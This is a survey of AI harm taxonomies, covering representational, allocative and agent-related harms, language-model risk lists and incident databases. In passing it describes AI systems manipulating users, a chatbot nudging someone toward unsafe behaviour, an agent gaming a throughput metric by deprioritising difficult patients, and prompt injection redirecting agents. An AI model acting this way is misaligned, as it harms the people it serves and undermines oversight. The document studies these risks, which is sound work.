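Allocative harm is the most familiar type. Housing advertisers who choose their audience by race, for instance, leave some people with fewer homes to rent or buy. Maria's refusal is an opportunity loss, and the season's income she lost is an economic loss.

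Speech recognition illustrates quality-of-service harm. Shelby and colleagues cite a study that found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or about 35 and 19 errors per 100 words. A speaker may respond by changing how she talks, which is increased labour, and may feel that the product was made for other people, which is alienation. If the software still garbles her message, she loses the benefit of using it. One user reported that a message conveyed the opposite of what the user meant and took up a lot of someone else's time.

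Interpersonal harms affect relations between people, or a person's sense of self. In one case, a woman left a controlling partner, who then began to appear wherever she was. After her car's air conditioner turned off while she was driving, she called customer support and discovered that a second person was using the car's app. Interpersonal harms can also occur without a human culprit, as when an app kept showing a woman adverts for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and gave her no way to stop them.

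Societal harms usually build up over time, and people often feel them only indirectly. Automated accounts can make an opinion seem far more widely held than it is, and data centres use energy and water on a scale that people can't see from a single query.

Three of the five definitions depend on group membership. A representational harm concerns how a system portrays social groups, an allocative harm falls on historically marginalised groups, and a quality-of-service harm requires a system to work worse for some groups than others. If a typing error led the bank to refuse a man who belonged to no marginalised group, he might lose as much as Maria did, but his loss would not count as an allocative harm. A regulator who wanted to count all wrongful refusals would need a broader definition.

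The taxonomy covers cases that fit badly on the Oxford map. Software that recommends a harmful dose to every patient diminishes health, and the theft of Maria's application is a privacy violation, a sub-type that includes security breaches. But the taxonomy has no separate type for opacity or accountability.

### Where the types overlap

The taxonomy lists alienation as both a representational harm and a quality-of-service harm. In the representational version, a system fails to recognise the relevance of someone's group, for example by labelling a photograph of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street". The quality-of-service version is the frustration of using a product that does not understand one's accent. The first is a slight to a group and the second is a feeling in a user, but they often occur together. In their collection, Shelby and colleagues found the representational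 version described only in the work they took it from.

Other boundaries are less clear. Their example of a cultural harm, an image search for "thug" that showed mostly Black men, is equally an example of stereotyping. They list artists' loss of income to imitations under economic loss, using an example from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy for language models, but list damage to creative industries as a whole under macro socio-economic harms. Someone counting harms would have to decide how many artists must lose income before the loss counts as societal.

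The sub-types also differ greatly in breadth. The team grouped 66 interpersonal codes and 68 societal codes into nine sub-types, about 15 codes each. They grouped the 35 codes in the other three types into 11 sub-types, about three codes each. As a result, "diminished health and well-being" covers collisions, emotional distress, misgendering and damaged reputations. These call for different remedies, so by the rule in *Measuring What Matters* the sub-type should be split. The representational types are finer partly because Shelby and colleagues adopted an existing classification of them.

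They accept grey areas and suggest looking for several harms in each case rather than just one. They also warn against relying on the taxonomy alone to quantify the harm a system may do. The taxonomy is therefore more suitable for prompting a design team to consider harms than for producing statistics.

Even as a prompt, the taxonomy carries a risk, which they call a paradox. With a list, a team doesn't have to rely on what its members happen to think of, but the list may also limit their imagination, because a team that has worked through 20 sub-types may feel it has finished. People without categories tend to name only a few kinds of harm, so the risk seems worth taking if the team also looks for harms that aren't on the list.

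### What counts as a representational harm

The six representational sub-types come from a 2021 workshop paper by Katzman and colleagues, who kept revising their list. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) credits them with five types. They published the full version of their paper in June 2023, less than two months before Shelby and colleagues presented six types, and it listed only four: reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. They classed the suffragist photograph as erasure, so alienation was no longer a separate type.

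Katzman and colleagues also reclassified the denial of self-identification. In their view, representational harm concerns a group's standing and affects all its members, whereas software that labels a non-binary person "man" harms that individual's autonomy. A pattern of such labels can still cause representational harms, for example by erasing non-binary people as a group if the software has no suitable label for them.

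Their finer distinctions matter because a remedy for one harm can cause another. Removing gender labels from software can avoid reifying gender, but it can also erase the groups those labels name. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the choice depends partly on how the software is used. A social media company might remove labels that could demean people, while the makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind users might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional wrong label.

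Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, define representational harms as changes in people's thoughts, feelings or emotions that may injure them. They imagine software that rates a loan applicant as a credit risk, though she gets the loan anyway. She has lost no resource, but the rating may lead her to think worse of herself, which they count as a representational harm. On Katzman and colleagues' definition, her lower opinion of herself would not be enough without some effect on her group's standing.

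Chien and Danks surveyed earlier definitions and found that all but one, the denial of self-identification, referred to observable behaviour, such as demeaning language. They object that this leaves the causes unclear, since biased output may create a prejudice or merely reflect one. They also argue that a negative association is not always wrong. An accurate finding that less-educated people are less creditworthy could help a government direct support to them, and hiding it could lead a lender to approve loans without offering that support.

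The label "behaviourist" only partly fits Katzman and colleagues' definition, which already refers to beliefs and attitudes. The main difference is that Katzman and colleagues are concerned with how society regards a group, while Chien and Danks include how the people portrayed regard themselves.

Psychologists have scales for some of these changes, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for anxiety. But few people would complete a questionnaire after every conversation with a chatbot, and those who did might be unusual. Chien and Danks therefore expect that investigators will often have to infer these hidden changes from behaviour. They add that the level of measurement matters, because being slightly discouraged from applying for a job may be trivial for one person but serious across a whole group.

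In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that many writers confuse what a system does with what happens as a result. They draw on J. L. Austin's speech act theory (1962), which separates the words of an utterance, the act a speaker performs with them, and the effects. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question but used to make a request, and one effect may be that someone passes the salt.

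Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are then acts, and the harm is an effect, the entrenchment of an unjust social hierarchy. Each act has a definition, illustrated here with invented remarks about carers:

- Stereotyping presents members of a group as alike, different from others, and marked as genuine members by some trait: "Real mothers put their careers second."
- Demeaning sets a group apart in a way that disempowers it, without treating a trait as the mark of a genuine member: "Carers are a burden on lenders."
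- Erasing disempowers people by denying differences that matter socially: "A career break is a career break, whoever takes it."

Corvi and colleagues divide the three acts into 36 patterns, with examples to show people who label text what to look for. They treat reification as an immediate consequence of all three acts rather than a fourth act. Because Chien and Danks classify effects on people, Corvi and colleagues regard that taxonomy as a complement to their own. They apply the same reasoning to reduced participation in public life, another proposed type. Nobody can detect it by reading a chatbot's output, and measuring it would probably require studying people's behavior over time.

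The separation is useful, but Corvi and colleagues weaken it by holding that a hierarchy becomes further entrenched as soon as a system generates the text. If so, a demeaning sentence that nobody reads has already done harm, and the link from act to effect is true by definition. Whether a given output changes anyone's attitude still has to be tested, which is close to the gap that Chien and Danks complained about.

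The focus on single acts also misses some patterns. Katzman and colleagues describe software that labels men by profession and women by appearance. Each label may be correct and inoffensive on its own, so the stereotype is visible only across many labels. Corvi and colleagues say their framework would need some adaptation to cover such cases.

Some of the 36 patterns depend on contested views about fairness. Corvi and colleagues list the statement that a group "shouldn't get special treatment" under erasure. Maria's bank could similarly defend its formula by saying that it treats every gap in employment alike. Someone who thinks lenders should apply identical rules to all applicants would call that fair, so two people who fully understood the definition might still disagree about whether the bank's statement disempowers carers.

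These disputes affect people who have to test products. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. They often could not use publicly available tests, because some did not meaningfully measure what they wanted to know and practical or institutional obstacles kept them from using others that might have helped. A clearer definition would address only the first problem. Katzman and colleagues add that any of five common ways of testing image software can bear on any of their four harms, so testers who report an accuracy figure, for example, have to state whether they were looking for stereotyping or erasure.

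### Anticipating harms with ECHO

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali used Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy to study which harms people expect from different biases. They want to help developers foresee harm while they can still change the data or the design. They chose five sources of bias: unrepresentative data, poor measurements, model design, flawed testing, and use in an unsuitable setting.

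The researchers applied the method to disease diagnosis and hiring. GPT-4 proposed lists of affected parties, which the researchers narrowed to four for each field. For diagnosis, these were a patient, marginalised patient groups, a developer and a healthcare institution. GPT-4 also drafted short scenarios, such as one involving a hiring system with a particular bias. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students, mostly from computer science and related fields, each judged two scenarios and picked up to two harms from the list. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

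They left out societal harms because these are too diffuse to trace to a particular design decision. That is reasonable for a tool aimed at developers, but it would never prompt a team that relied on it to consider energy use or damage to elections.

The answers varied by field. For patients, diminished health and well-being was the most common choice, or tied for it, under all five biases, chosen by 47% to 80% of respondents. For job applicants, answers centred on lost opportunities, which 72% chose when developers had tested the system on unbalanced data. For patient groups, answers also seemed to depend on the type of bias. When measurements were poor, 79% expected stereotyping and 63% a denial of self-identification, while respondents more often linked flawed testing to alienation.

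Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether different biases lead people to expect different harms, with a separate statistical test for each of the eight combinations of field and affected party. Only patient groups showed a clear difference (p = 0.001). Four other combinations passed a lenient threshold of 0.10, and three did not. With eight tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce nearly one pass on average. Each scenario had only about 16 responses, and the researchers describe results near the threshold as tentative.

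Some students also misread the categories, choosing technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that depicted none. For developers of a hiring system trained on unrepresentative data, 12% of respondents, or about two people, chose this category. The association was still significant in a follow-up test (p = 0.004), so even a low p-value in this study can be based on very few answers.

The breadth of Shelby and colleagues' sub-types also makes some answers ambiguous. For four of the five biases, at least half of the students chose diminished health and well-being as the harm to the healthcare institution. An institution has no health in the ordinary sense, and Tantalaki and colleagues interpret the answer as damage to its reputation, which the sub-type includes. But the students may have been thinking of the institution's patients. Separate sub-types for injury and reputation would have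 shown which they meant.

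## Taxonomies for language models and AI agents

Most of the cases behind Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy involve software that scores, ranks or labels people. A language model produces text instead. It is trained to estimate how likely each sequence of words is, and it uses those estimates to build a reply one word or part of a word at a time.

Suppose Maria's bank adds a chatbot to its website. She asks whether she can apply for a loan after a two-year career break, and the chatbot wrongly replies that the bank requires five years of continuous work. She never applies, so the bank has no refusal to review. Unlike a credit score, a chatbot could also help a thief write convincing emails to the bank's customers. A taxonomy for language models therefore has to cover readers' beliefs and users' intentions as well as the system's errors.

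An AI agent also pursues a goal over several steps with some independence, for example by reading files, sending messages and changing records. An agent that handled the bank's applications could misread Maria's tax return and close her file before any employee saw it.

### Six areas of risk in 2022

In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) sort the risks of operating large language models into six areas. Most of them worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. They listed possible risks in workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers. To understand these risks and look for gaps, they then read sources ranging from technical tests to gender studies, policy papers and news reports.

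They call a risk "observed" if it had already occurred in language models. An "anticipated" risk had not yet occurred, but experience with other language technologies led them to think it likely enough to deserve attention. The abstract gives the total as 21 risks, but the article has headings for only 20, ten of each kind.

| Area | Observed by 2022 | Anticipated in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech; norms that exclude people; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
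| Information hazards | Leaks of private data | Correct inferences about private matters |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad advice, for example in medicine or law | None |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Code for cyberattacks; fraud and targeted manipulation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes in the identity given to an assistant | Overreliance on humanlike systems; use of people's trust to obtain private information; nudging, deception and manipulation |
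| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental damage from operating models | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access to the benefits |

The evidence for the observed risks came from models that are now several generations old. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, completed an analogy by linking "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. Its predecessor, GPT-2, reproduced people's phone numbers and email addresses from web pages in its training data, even when no one was trying to trick it.

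Weidinger and colleagues trace misinformation to the fact that a language model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be false. Training it only on true sentences would not be enough, because "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" consist of nearly the same words, and whether "Obama is US president" is true depends on when someone says it. Larger models answered factual questions better on the whole, but the group doubts that size alone would solve the problem and points to models that look up sources.

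The six areas are based on different criteria. Information hazards and misinformation differ in whether the output is true. Malicious uses depend on the user's intent, and interaction harms on whether the system holds a conversation. Privacy risks are therefore split among three areas, and an auditor looking for all of them would have to check each area. Leaks are information hazards, mass surveillance is a malicious use, and the secrets people tell a humanlike chatbot come under interaction harms.

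Opacity and accountability, two of the main themes of the Oxford map, have no area of their own. The article mentions opacity only as something that worsens discrimination, because victims of a model nobody can explain find it harder to seek redress. It mentions accountability only in connection with humanlike chatbots, which people may hold responsible instead of the developers.

The labels "observed" and "anticipated" are useful for planning, since a developer can measure a leak that has happened but can only prepare for a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet. The labels don't rank the risks by seriousness. Weidinger and colleagues discuss evidence and remedies for the observed risks in detail and describe the anticipated ones more briefly.

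### The 2023 list and its three layers

The group changed its headings from one publication to the next. Its preprint, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), had six areas with slightly different names. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) also list six areas, but they cover systems that produce images, audio and video as well as text. They present the list as a synthesis of earlier taxonomies, which they needed for a survey of safety tests. They call it a taxonomy of harm, but title its table an overview of risks.

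| 2022 area | Nearest 2023 area | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity | Includes images, such as pictures of only Christian churches in response to "a house of worship" |
| Information hazards | Information and safety | Adds hazardous information to private and sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | The short definition no longer excludes users who mean to deceive |
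| Malicious uses | Malicious use | Little change |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity | Named after what people lose, and adds the loss of meaningful human control |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental | Its example is poorly paid data labellers, whom the 2022 article left out because their work comes before a model is in operation |

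The label "anticipated" can also go out of date quickly. In 2022 the group had only anticipated that humanlike chatbots might manipulate people. In its 2023 list, the group gave as an example of harm to autonomy a system that became someone's trusted partner and nudged that person towards unsafe behaviour, citing a report from that year.

Later writers sometimes confuse the two lists. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* gives the 2023 headings but credits them to the 2022 article. Because of this confusion, two studies that both cite "Weidinger 2022" could report different amounts of stereotyping in the same cases. For example, an assistant whose female voice and deferential manner reinforce a stereotype is an interaction harm in the 2022 taxonomy, but a coder using the 2023 headings would more naturally choose representation. Slattery and colleagues used the 2022 headings as the starting point for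 their own classification by subject.

The more original part of the 2023 work is a division of safety testing into three layers:

- Capability: what the system and its technical parts can do, such as how often it produces false statements.
- Human interaction: what happens when people use it, such as whether they believe those statements.
- Systemic impact: effects on society, the economy or the environment, such as a loss of trust in shared sources of information.

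The layers describe what is measured, so a single harm can appear in all three. At Maria's bank, a capability test would count the chatbot's wrong answers about eligibility. A study of interaction would examine whether applicants act on those answers or phone the bank to confirm them. A systemic study would measure whether fewer carers apply for loans once many banks use similar chatbots. A low error rate in the first test would not answer the other two questions, because people may stop checking the answers of a chatbot that is nearly always right.

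Weidinger and colleagues borrow this reasoning from safety engineering, where testing components separately can miss failures caused by interactions among the components and their users. Combinations of content can also cause harm. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a photograph of a skunk but may be harassment under a photograph of a group of people, and testing captions and photographs separately would not detect the problem.

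The group then collected the safety evaluations of generative systems that its members and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. About 75% covered only text, four covered audio, and none covered video. Most measured capability, and few looked at interaction or systemic impact. Even the 83 evaluations of representation harms were narrow, with 17% about gender and occupation and little attention to age, religion or disability. The search was not systematic and the collection is now three years old, so the counts are a poor guide to the present. They do illustrate how taxonomies, unlike the principle lists, can be used to find harms that nobody has a way to measure.

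### What the ethics literature discusses

In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff (2024) sorts the ethical concerns raised in the literature. His searches returned 1,674 results, or 1,120 after removing duplicates, and 162 of these met his criteria. He added 17 reviews and taxonomies found through reference lists and later monitoring, for a total of 179 papers, all from 2021 onwards. He labelled every passage that made an ethical point, identified 378 distinct issues, and grouped them into 19 topics. He ranked the topics by number of mentions, and one paper can mention a topic many times.

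| Rank by mentions | Topics in order |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Fairness, safety, harmful content, hallucinations, privacy, interaction risks |
| 7–12 | Security, education, alignment, cybercrime, governance, labour displacement |
| 13–19 | Transparency, evaluation, sustainability, art and creativity, copyright, writing and research, miscellaneous |

In these taxonomies, hallucinations are false statements that a model produces without anyone intending it. Safety covers threats from AI systems, up to human extinction, while security covers threats to them, such as "jailbreaking", in which a user gets around a model's restrictions. Alignment means training systems to behave according to human values.

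The biggest change from the principle lists of the late 2010s is in the treatment of accountability, which was among their most common themes. Hagendorff places it under "miscellaneous" because few papers discuss it and those that do are often vague. Transparency, which was just as prominent in the earlier lists, ranks thirteenth in Hagendorff's taxonomy.

Hagendorff concludes that accountability has lost importance, but his review is hard to compare with the earlier ones. Those studied guidelines, while his included only scientific papers and explicitly excluded policy papers and white papers, where one would expect to find discussion of who is accountable for a system.

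His search terms also affected the ranking. They included "AI safety" and "AI alignment", and in two of his five requests to an AI-based search engine, he asked for papers in those fields. No search term mentioned accountability, transparency or privacy. Safety therefore ranks high partly because of the search, as Hagendorff acknowledges in general terms. The search explains less well why fairness ranks first, since no search term named it either. But his fairness topic is broad enough to include the concentration of power in large AI companies, unequal access to the technology and the lack of diversity among researchers.

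The 19 topics also mix problems, responses to problems, and settings in which many problems occur. Hallucination is a problem, governance and evaluation are responses, and education is a setting. A fabricated reference in a student's essay could fall under hallucinations, education or writing. Hagendorff, the sole author, accepts that the topics overlap and that the grouping is partly subjective, and he reports no measure of coder agreement.

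He also argues that the literature concentrates on risks and neglects benefits, and that writers repeat one another's warnings until a risk seems established. For example, many papers state that language models leak personal information. He thinks a leak is a real violation of privacy only if the model connects the information with a particular person, and he cites evidence that models are poor at this. That standard seems too strict, because strangers can call a leaked phone number without knowing whose it is.

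He also gives the example of carbon emissions, citing a comparison in which AI systems emitted less than people doing the same tasks. That comparison measures emissions per task, while the environmental concern is about total emissions. The 2022 taxonomy had already noted that cheaper computing may lead people to do so much more of it that energy use stays the same or rises.

Hagendorff also found little evidence in research up to early 2024 that models increased the danger from cyberattacks or biological weapons. Models have since become far better at exploiting software flaws, so at least the warning about cyberattacks now has more support. Hagendorff adds that the literature rarely considered agents.

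### Classifying the risks of agents at work

Several lists of agent risks appeared in 2025, including one by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. These lists deal mainly with technical failures, such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page redirect an agent, and faults that spread from one agent to another. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, published in August 2026, Gabriele La Malfa and colleagues argue that such lists include too little about the people who work alongside agents.

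This classification sorts risks, most of which are hypothetical cases generated by a language model. It builds on a three-layer framework from 2023 and divides the capability layer into agents, their goals and their environment. The division helps describe failures in which no component is broken. For example, if a hospital judges a diagnostic agent by the number of cases it completes, the agent may put difficult patients last.

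La Malfa and colleagues took 2,078 computer-based tasks, covering 209 jobs, from a United States government database of occupations. They gave each task to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a description of their layers, and asked for up to five risk scenarios. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task, each with a severity level and a label for whether the agent assists a worker ("augmentation") or does the task alone ("automation").

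They matched each scenario to an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks and based new categories on the scenarios that did not fit. They also used 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study in which researchers deliberately provoked agents. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories.

| Group | Categories and their share of the 8,356 generated scenarios |
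|---|---|
| Agent execution | Erroneous actions 30.6%; defective outputs 8.0%; discriminatory outcomes 4.2%; manipulative behaviour 0.1% |
| Human | Capability erosion 21.3%; physical risks 5.6%; psychological and social risks 4.1%; employment displacement 1.0% |
| Organisational | Operational failures 8.9%; reputational risks 6.2%; financial losses 5.8%; strategic failures 3.5% |
| Societal | Societal functioning 0.4%; environment and ecosystems 0.4%; geopolitical and security risks 0% |

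Erroneous actions include misreading a situation, giving bad advice and carrying out a task wrongly. The agent that misread Maria's tax return would belong in this category. In 69.5% of these scenarios the agent was assisting a worker, who then acted on its mistake. Only 57 scenarios (0.7%) involved outright fabrication, although hallucination is the fourth most discussed topic in Hagendorff's review.

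Capability erosion means that workers lose skills or stop exercising judgement. Most of these scenarios (1,420 of 1,782) describe people who no longer question or check what an agent produces. Automation researchers have warned since the 1980s that people who supervise a reliable machine get too little practice to take over when it fails. A loan officer who has approved an agent's recommendations for three years may not notice that the agent has misread Maria's file.

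### What generated scenarios can show

La Malfa and colleagues warn that the percentages describe their collection of scenarios and do not estimate how often the risks occur in real workplaces. A different model, prompt or set of tasks could change the proportions. The 30.6% figure for erroneous actions is therefore not a forecast of their share of real problems with agents, and the finding that 88% of the scenarios are of high or critical severity is not a measure of actual damage.

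Some of the patterns also follow from the definitions. La Malfa and colleagues define automation as an agent doing a task without a worker, so nobody remains on that task whose judgement could fade. This helps explain why 97% of the capability erosion scenarios involve augmentation, and why 98.8% of the scenarios about lost jobs involve automation. They take the 97% figure as evidence that keeping a person involved is not automatically safe. That warning is reasonable, but the older research on automation supports it more than this percentage does.

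To check whether the scenarios were believable, the researchers recruited 45 workers from ten occupations, who gave an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. The article describes this as an evaluation of 450 scenarios, but workers in the same occupation all rated the same ten, so the 450 ratings cover only 100 different scenarios, about 1% of the total. A second language model rated all the scenarios and gave higher scores for plausibility (4.81) but much lower ones for originality (1.80, compared with the workers' 2.96).

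Plausibility is a weak test of risk, because a believable story can describe something that seldom happens. The low originality scores suggest another limit, which is that the generating model may repeat the blind spots of the people whose writing it learned from. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* provides some evidence of such blind spots. It compared risks described by developers and researchers with reported incidents and found that both groups gave too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of the incidents.

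None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into the category for geopolitical and security risks, which exists only because La Malfa and colleagues added real incidents. This is the clearest sign that generation missed some risks. Only eight scenarios fell into the category for manipulative behaviour by agents. A prompt about a single job task is unlikely to elicit a scenario about international conflict, however serious that risk is.

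Generating scenarios is better suited to finding possible harms than to measuring them. Incident databases contain only harms that somebody noticed and reported, so they may miss a gradual loss of skill. A scenario describing such a loss can prompt a bank to test whether its loan officers still catch errors in a sample of files. The test would provide evidence of whether the risk is real, which the scenario alone does not.

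### Ten earlier classifications and a test with 26 workers

La Malfa and colleagues looked for their categories in ten earlier classifications, including Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, the AI Risk Repository and schemes from Microsoft, Sony and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. For each category, they recorded a full match, a partial match or no match.

- Discriminatory outcomes had a full match in nine of the ten, and physical risks in seven.
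- Operational failures and strategic failures had no full match anywhere. They were entirely absent from eight and seven classifications respectively.
- Erroneous actions had a full match in only two. Elsewhere they appeared, if at all, as general inaccuracy.
- Manipulative behaviour by an agent had a full match in two, a 2025 report on risks from multiple agents and the AI Risk Repository. The others treated deception as something people do with a model or left it out.

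Some of these gaps are not faults. Shelby and colleagues set out to classify harms to people and societies, which excludes a company's failed strategy. An employer may need a category for its own losses, but adding one changes whose interests the taxonomy serves. The comparison also consisted only of searching old lists for the new categories, so it could not reveal that none of the 15 main categories is about privacy, which is central to most of the schemes in earlier sections.

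La Malfa and colleagues then had 26 workers each classify five scenarios with three taxonomies: the new one, the generative AI taxonomy it was developed from, and the AI Risk Repository's classification by subject. The workers came from software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance, and all used AI daily. The scenarios included generated cases and real incidents that the researchers had held back when building the taxonomy.

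In 130 comparisons between the new taxonomy and the older generative AI taxonomy, participants preferred the new one 54 times and the older one 30 times, with 46 ties. The new one was therefore preferred in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties, but in 42% of all comparisons. The average ratings for ease of use were also close, at 5.75 out of 7 for the new taxonomy and 5.46 for the older one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the test treated the 130 ratings as independent although each person gave five. The new taxonomy also had an advantage because every scenario was about agents at work, the subject it was built for.

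Participants found a suitable category for 97.7% of the scenarios with the new taxonomy, 96.2% with the generative AI one and 96.9% with the AI Risk Repository's. With 130 scenarios, the differences are only one or two scenarios. The article does not report whether different participants chose the same category for the same scenario, so its evidence of usability concerns only how easy people found the task.

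Participants put 52% of their AI Risk Repository classifications into a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", so the researchers excluded it from the pairwise comparison. Nearly everything fit somewhere in the Repository, but the classifications revealed little about how anyone had been harmed. A family doctor preferred the new taxonomy because it captured the danger to a patient who receives the wrong medicine, whereas the Repository's category emphasised the technical failure. A developer who has to repair the agent might well prefer the Repository's category.

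## Taxonomies built from records of incidents

Some groups build their taxonomies from events that have already happened, whereas Shelby and colleagues took their harms from published research and La Malfa and colleagues had a language model invent most of their cases. These groups read public databases of incidents in which AI or other automated systems caused harm, and revise their categories when they find problems with them while classifying the recorded cases. The two main taxonomies of this kind, from the AIAAIC repository and a research centre at Georgetown University, both sort harms.

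### From news reports to categories

Three databases supply most of the cases. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). AIAAIC, the name of the second repository, stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that groups news reports automatically. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD monitor.

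Anyone sorting incidents first has to decide what counts as an incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that the AIID accepts near misses, such as self-driving cars that ran red lights without hitting anyone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that other definitions exclude harm that did not happen.

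Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Translation software can make the same sexist error for thousands of users, and a disinformation campaign can run for years. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode, including any later lawsuits, as a single incident. This makes the number of incidents a poor guide to the number of victims, because a bank that wrongly refused 500 carers would count once, as would a chatbot that insulted one customer.

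Coders then read each record and assign it to categories. Some taxonomies classify the harm that occurred, while others classify its cause. The AIID hosts both kinds. One of them, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault occurred, and marks each answer as known or potential. It is of little use for classifying a deepfake that worked as its maker intended, because there was no technical fault.

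### The AIAAIC taxonomy

In 2024 the AIAAIC repository held more than 1,500 entries, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal and research reports. Its existing categories had become hard to manage. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* describes their replacement, which more than 25 volunteers worked on from June 2023. The volunteers used the incidents to develop and test the new categories. They also surveyed about 50 users of the repository, reviewed earlier taxonomies, consulted human rights charters for their first definitions, and showed a draft to outside experts.

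The group defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" that results from using a system. It sorts 69 specific harms into nine types.

| Type | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation; loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury; property damage |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction; over-reliance; trauma |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation; loss of trust |
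| Financial and business | 7 | Lost earnings; lost opportunities; monopolisation |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination; loss of privacy; loss of due process |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Stereotyping; job losses; damage to public health |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference; concentration of power |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions; excessive use of water |

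An incident can involve several harms, including several of the same type. Coders mark each harm as actual if the sources explicitly state that it happened, or as potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely. A coder would record the bank's refusal of Maria as a lost opportunity, and also as discrimination if they accepted that the bank had treated carers unfairly.

Some of the names could mislead people who combine datasets. In this taxonomy, "sexualisation" means sexual interest in a technology. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* and used the same word for sexual depictions of a child. Their example is a group of Spanish pupils who used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. Merging the two datasets by name would put these girls in the same category as adults attracted to a chatbot.

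Abercrombie and colleagues checked which of their nine types of harm appeared in eight earlier taxonomies, including those from the OECD, Microsoft, Sony and Shelby and colleagues. Psychological harms appear in seven of the eight, as do political and economic harms. Autonomy, reputational and environmental harms each appear in only three. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy covers eight of the nine types, more than any other.

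The comparison favours the new taxonomy because its rows are that taxonomy's own types, so a harm covered only by an earlier scheme would have no row. The ticks also depend on how closely someone reads each scheme. Shelby and colleagues' scheme has no tick for reputational harm, although it includes damage to reputation under diminished health and well-being.

Between February and April 2024, the volunteers tested their definitions by labelling incidents from the repository in nine rounds. They chose some incidents at random and others because they were clearly different, and produced over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. A purpose-built tool showed where the labels differed and calculated an agreement score for each incident. The group then discussed the disputed definitions and revised them from week to week.

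This is a sensible way to find confusing definitions but a weak test of the finished taxonomy. The 39 incidents are less than 3% of the repository, too few to test 69 harms properly. The coders had also spent weeks discussing the definitions, so any rise in agreement could reflect shared habits as well as clearer wording. The paper does not include the scores.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a framework that other groups can adapt to their own data. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, based it partly on a year of annotating about 100 AIID incidents. It requires four elements for an AI harm:

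1. An entity, such as a person, company or place, that experienced
2. a harm event (harm that occurred) or a harm issue (harm that could reasonably occur),
3. with a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

A system is directly linked to a harm if the harm would not have happened had the system behaved differently or not been involved. When a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, the link was not direct, because staff had not applied the brakes after maintenance.

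CSET lets each user of the framework define AI. Its own version for the AIID excludes statistical formulas and hand-written rules, so it omits a formula for estimating kidney function that understated the risk to African-American patients for decades. That exclusion suits a study of machine learning, but a study of algorithmic systems in general should include the case.

Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it, as with a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly. For example, a bystander may see a child cry while watching a violent video online, but the child could be harmed without crying.

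CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. Its annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Some people might say this only disappointed the fans, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

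For the AIID, CSET kept only three categories of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It left privacy and psychological harm as possible additions, although its general framework includes privacy. It chose the three partly because they appeared relatively often in the database and annotators could assess them with more certainty. These reasons are practical, but they favor harms that are easy to see. If a loss of privacy rarely reaches the news, it looks too uncommon to need a category, and without a category nobody counts the cases that do appear.

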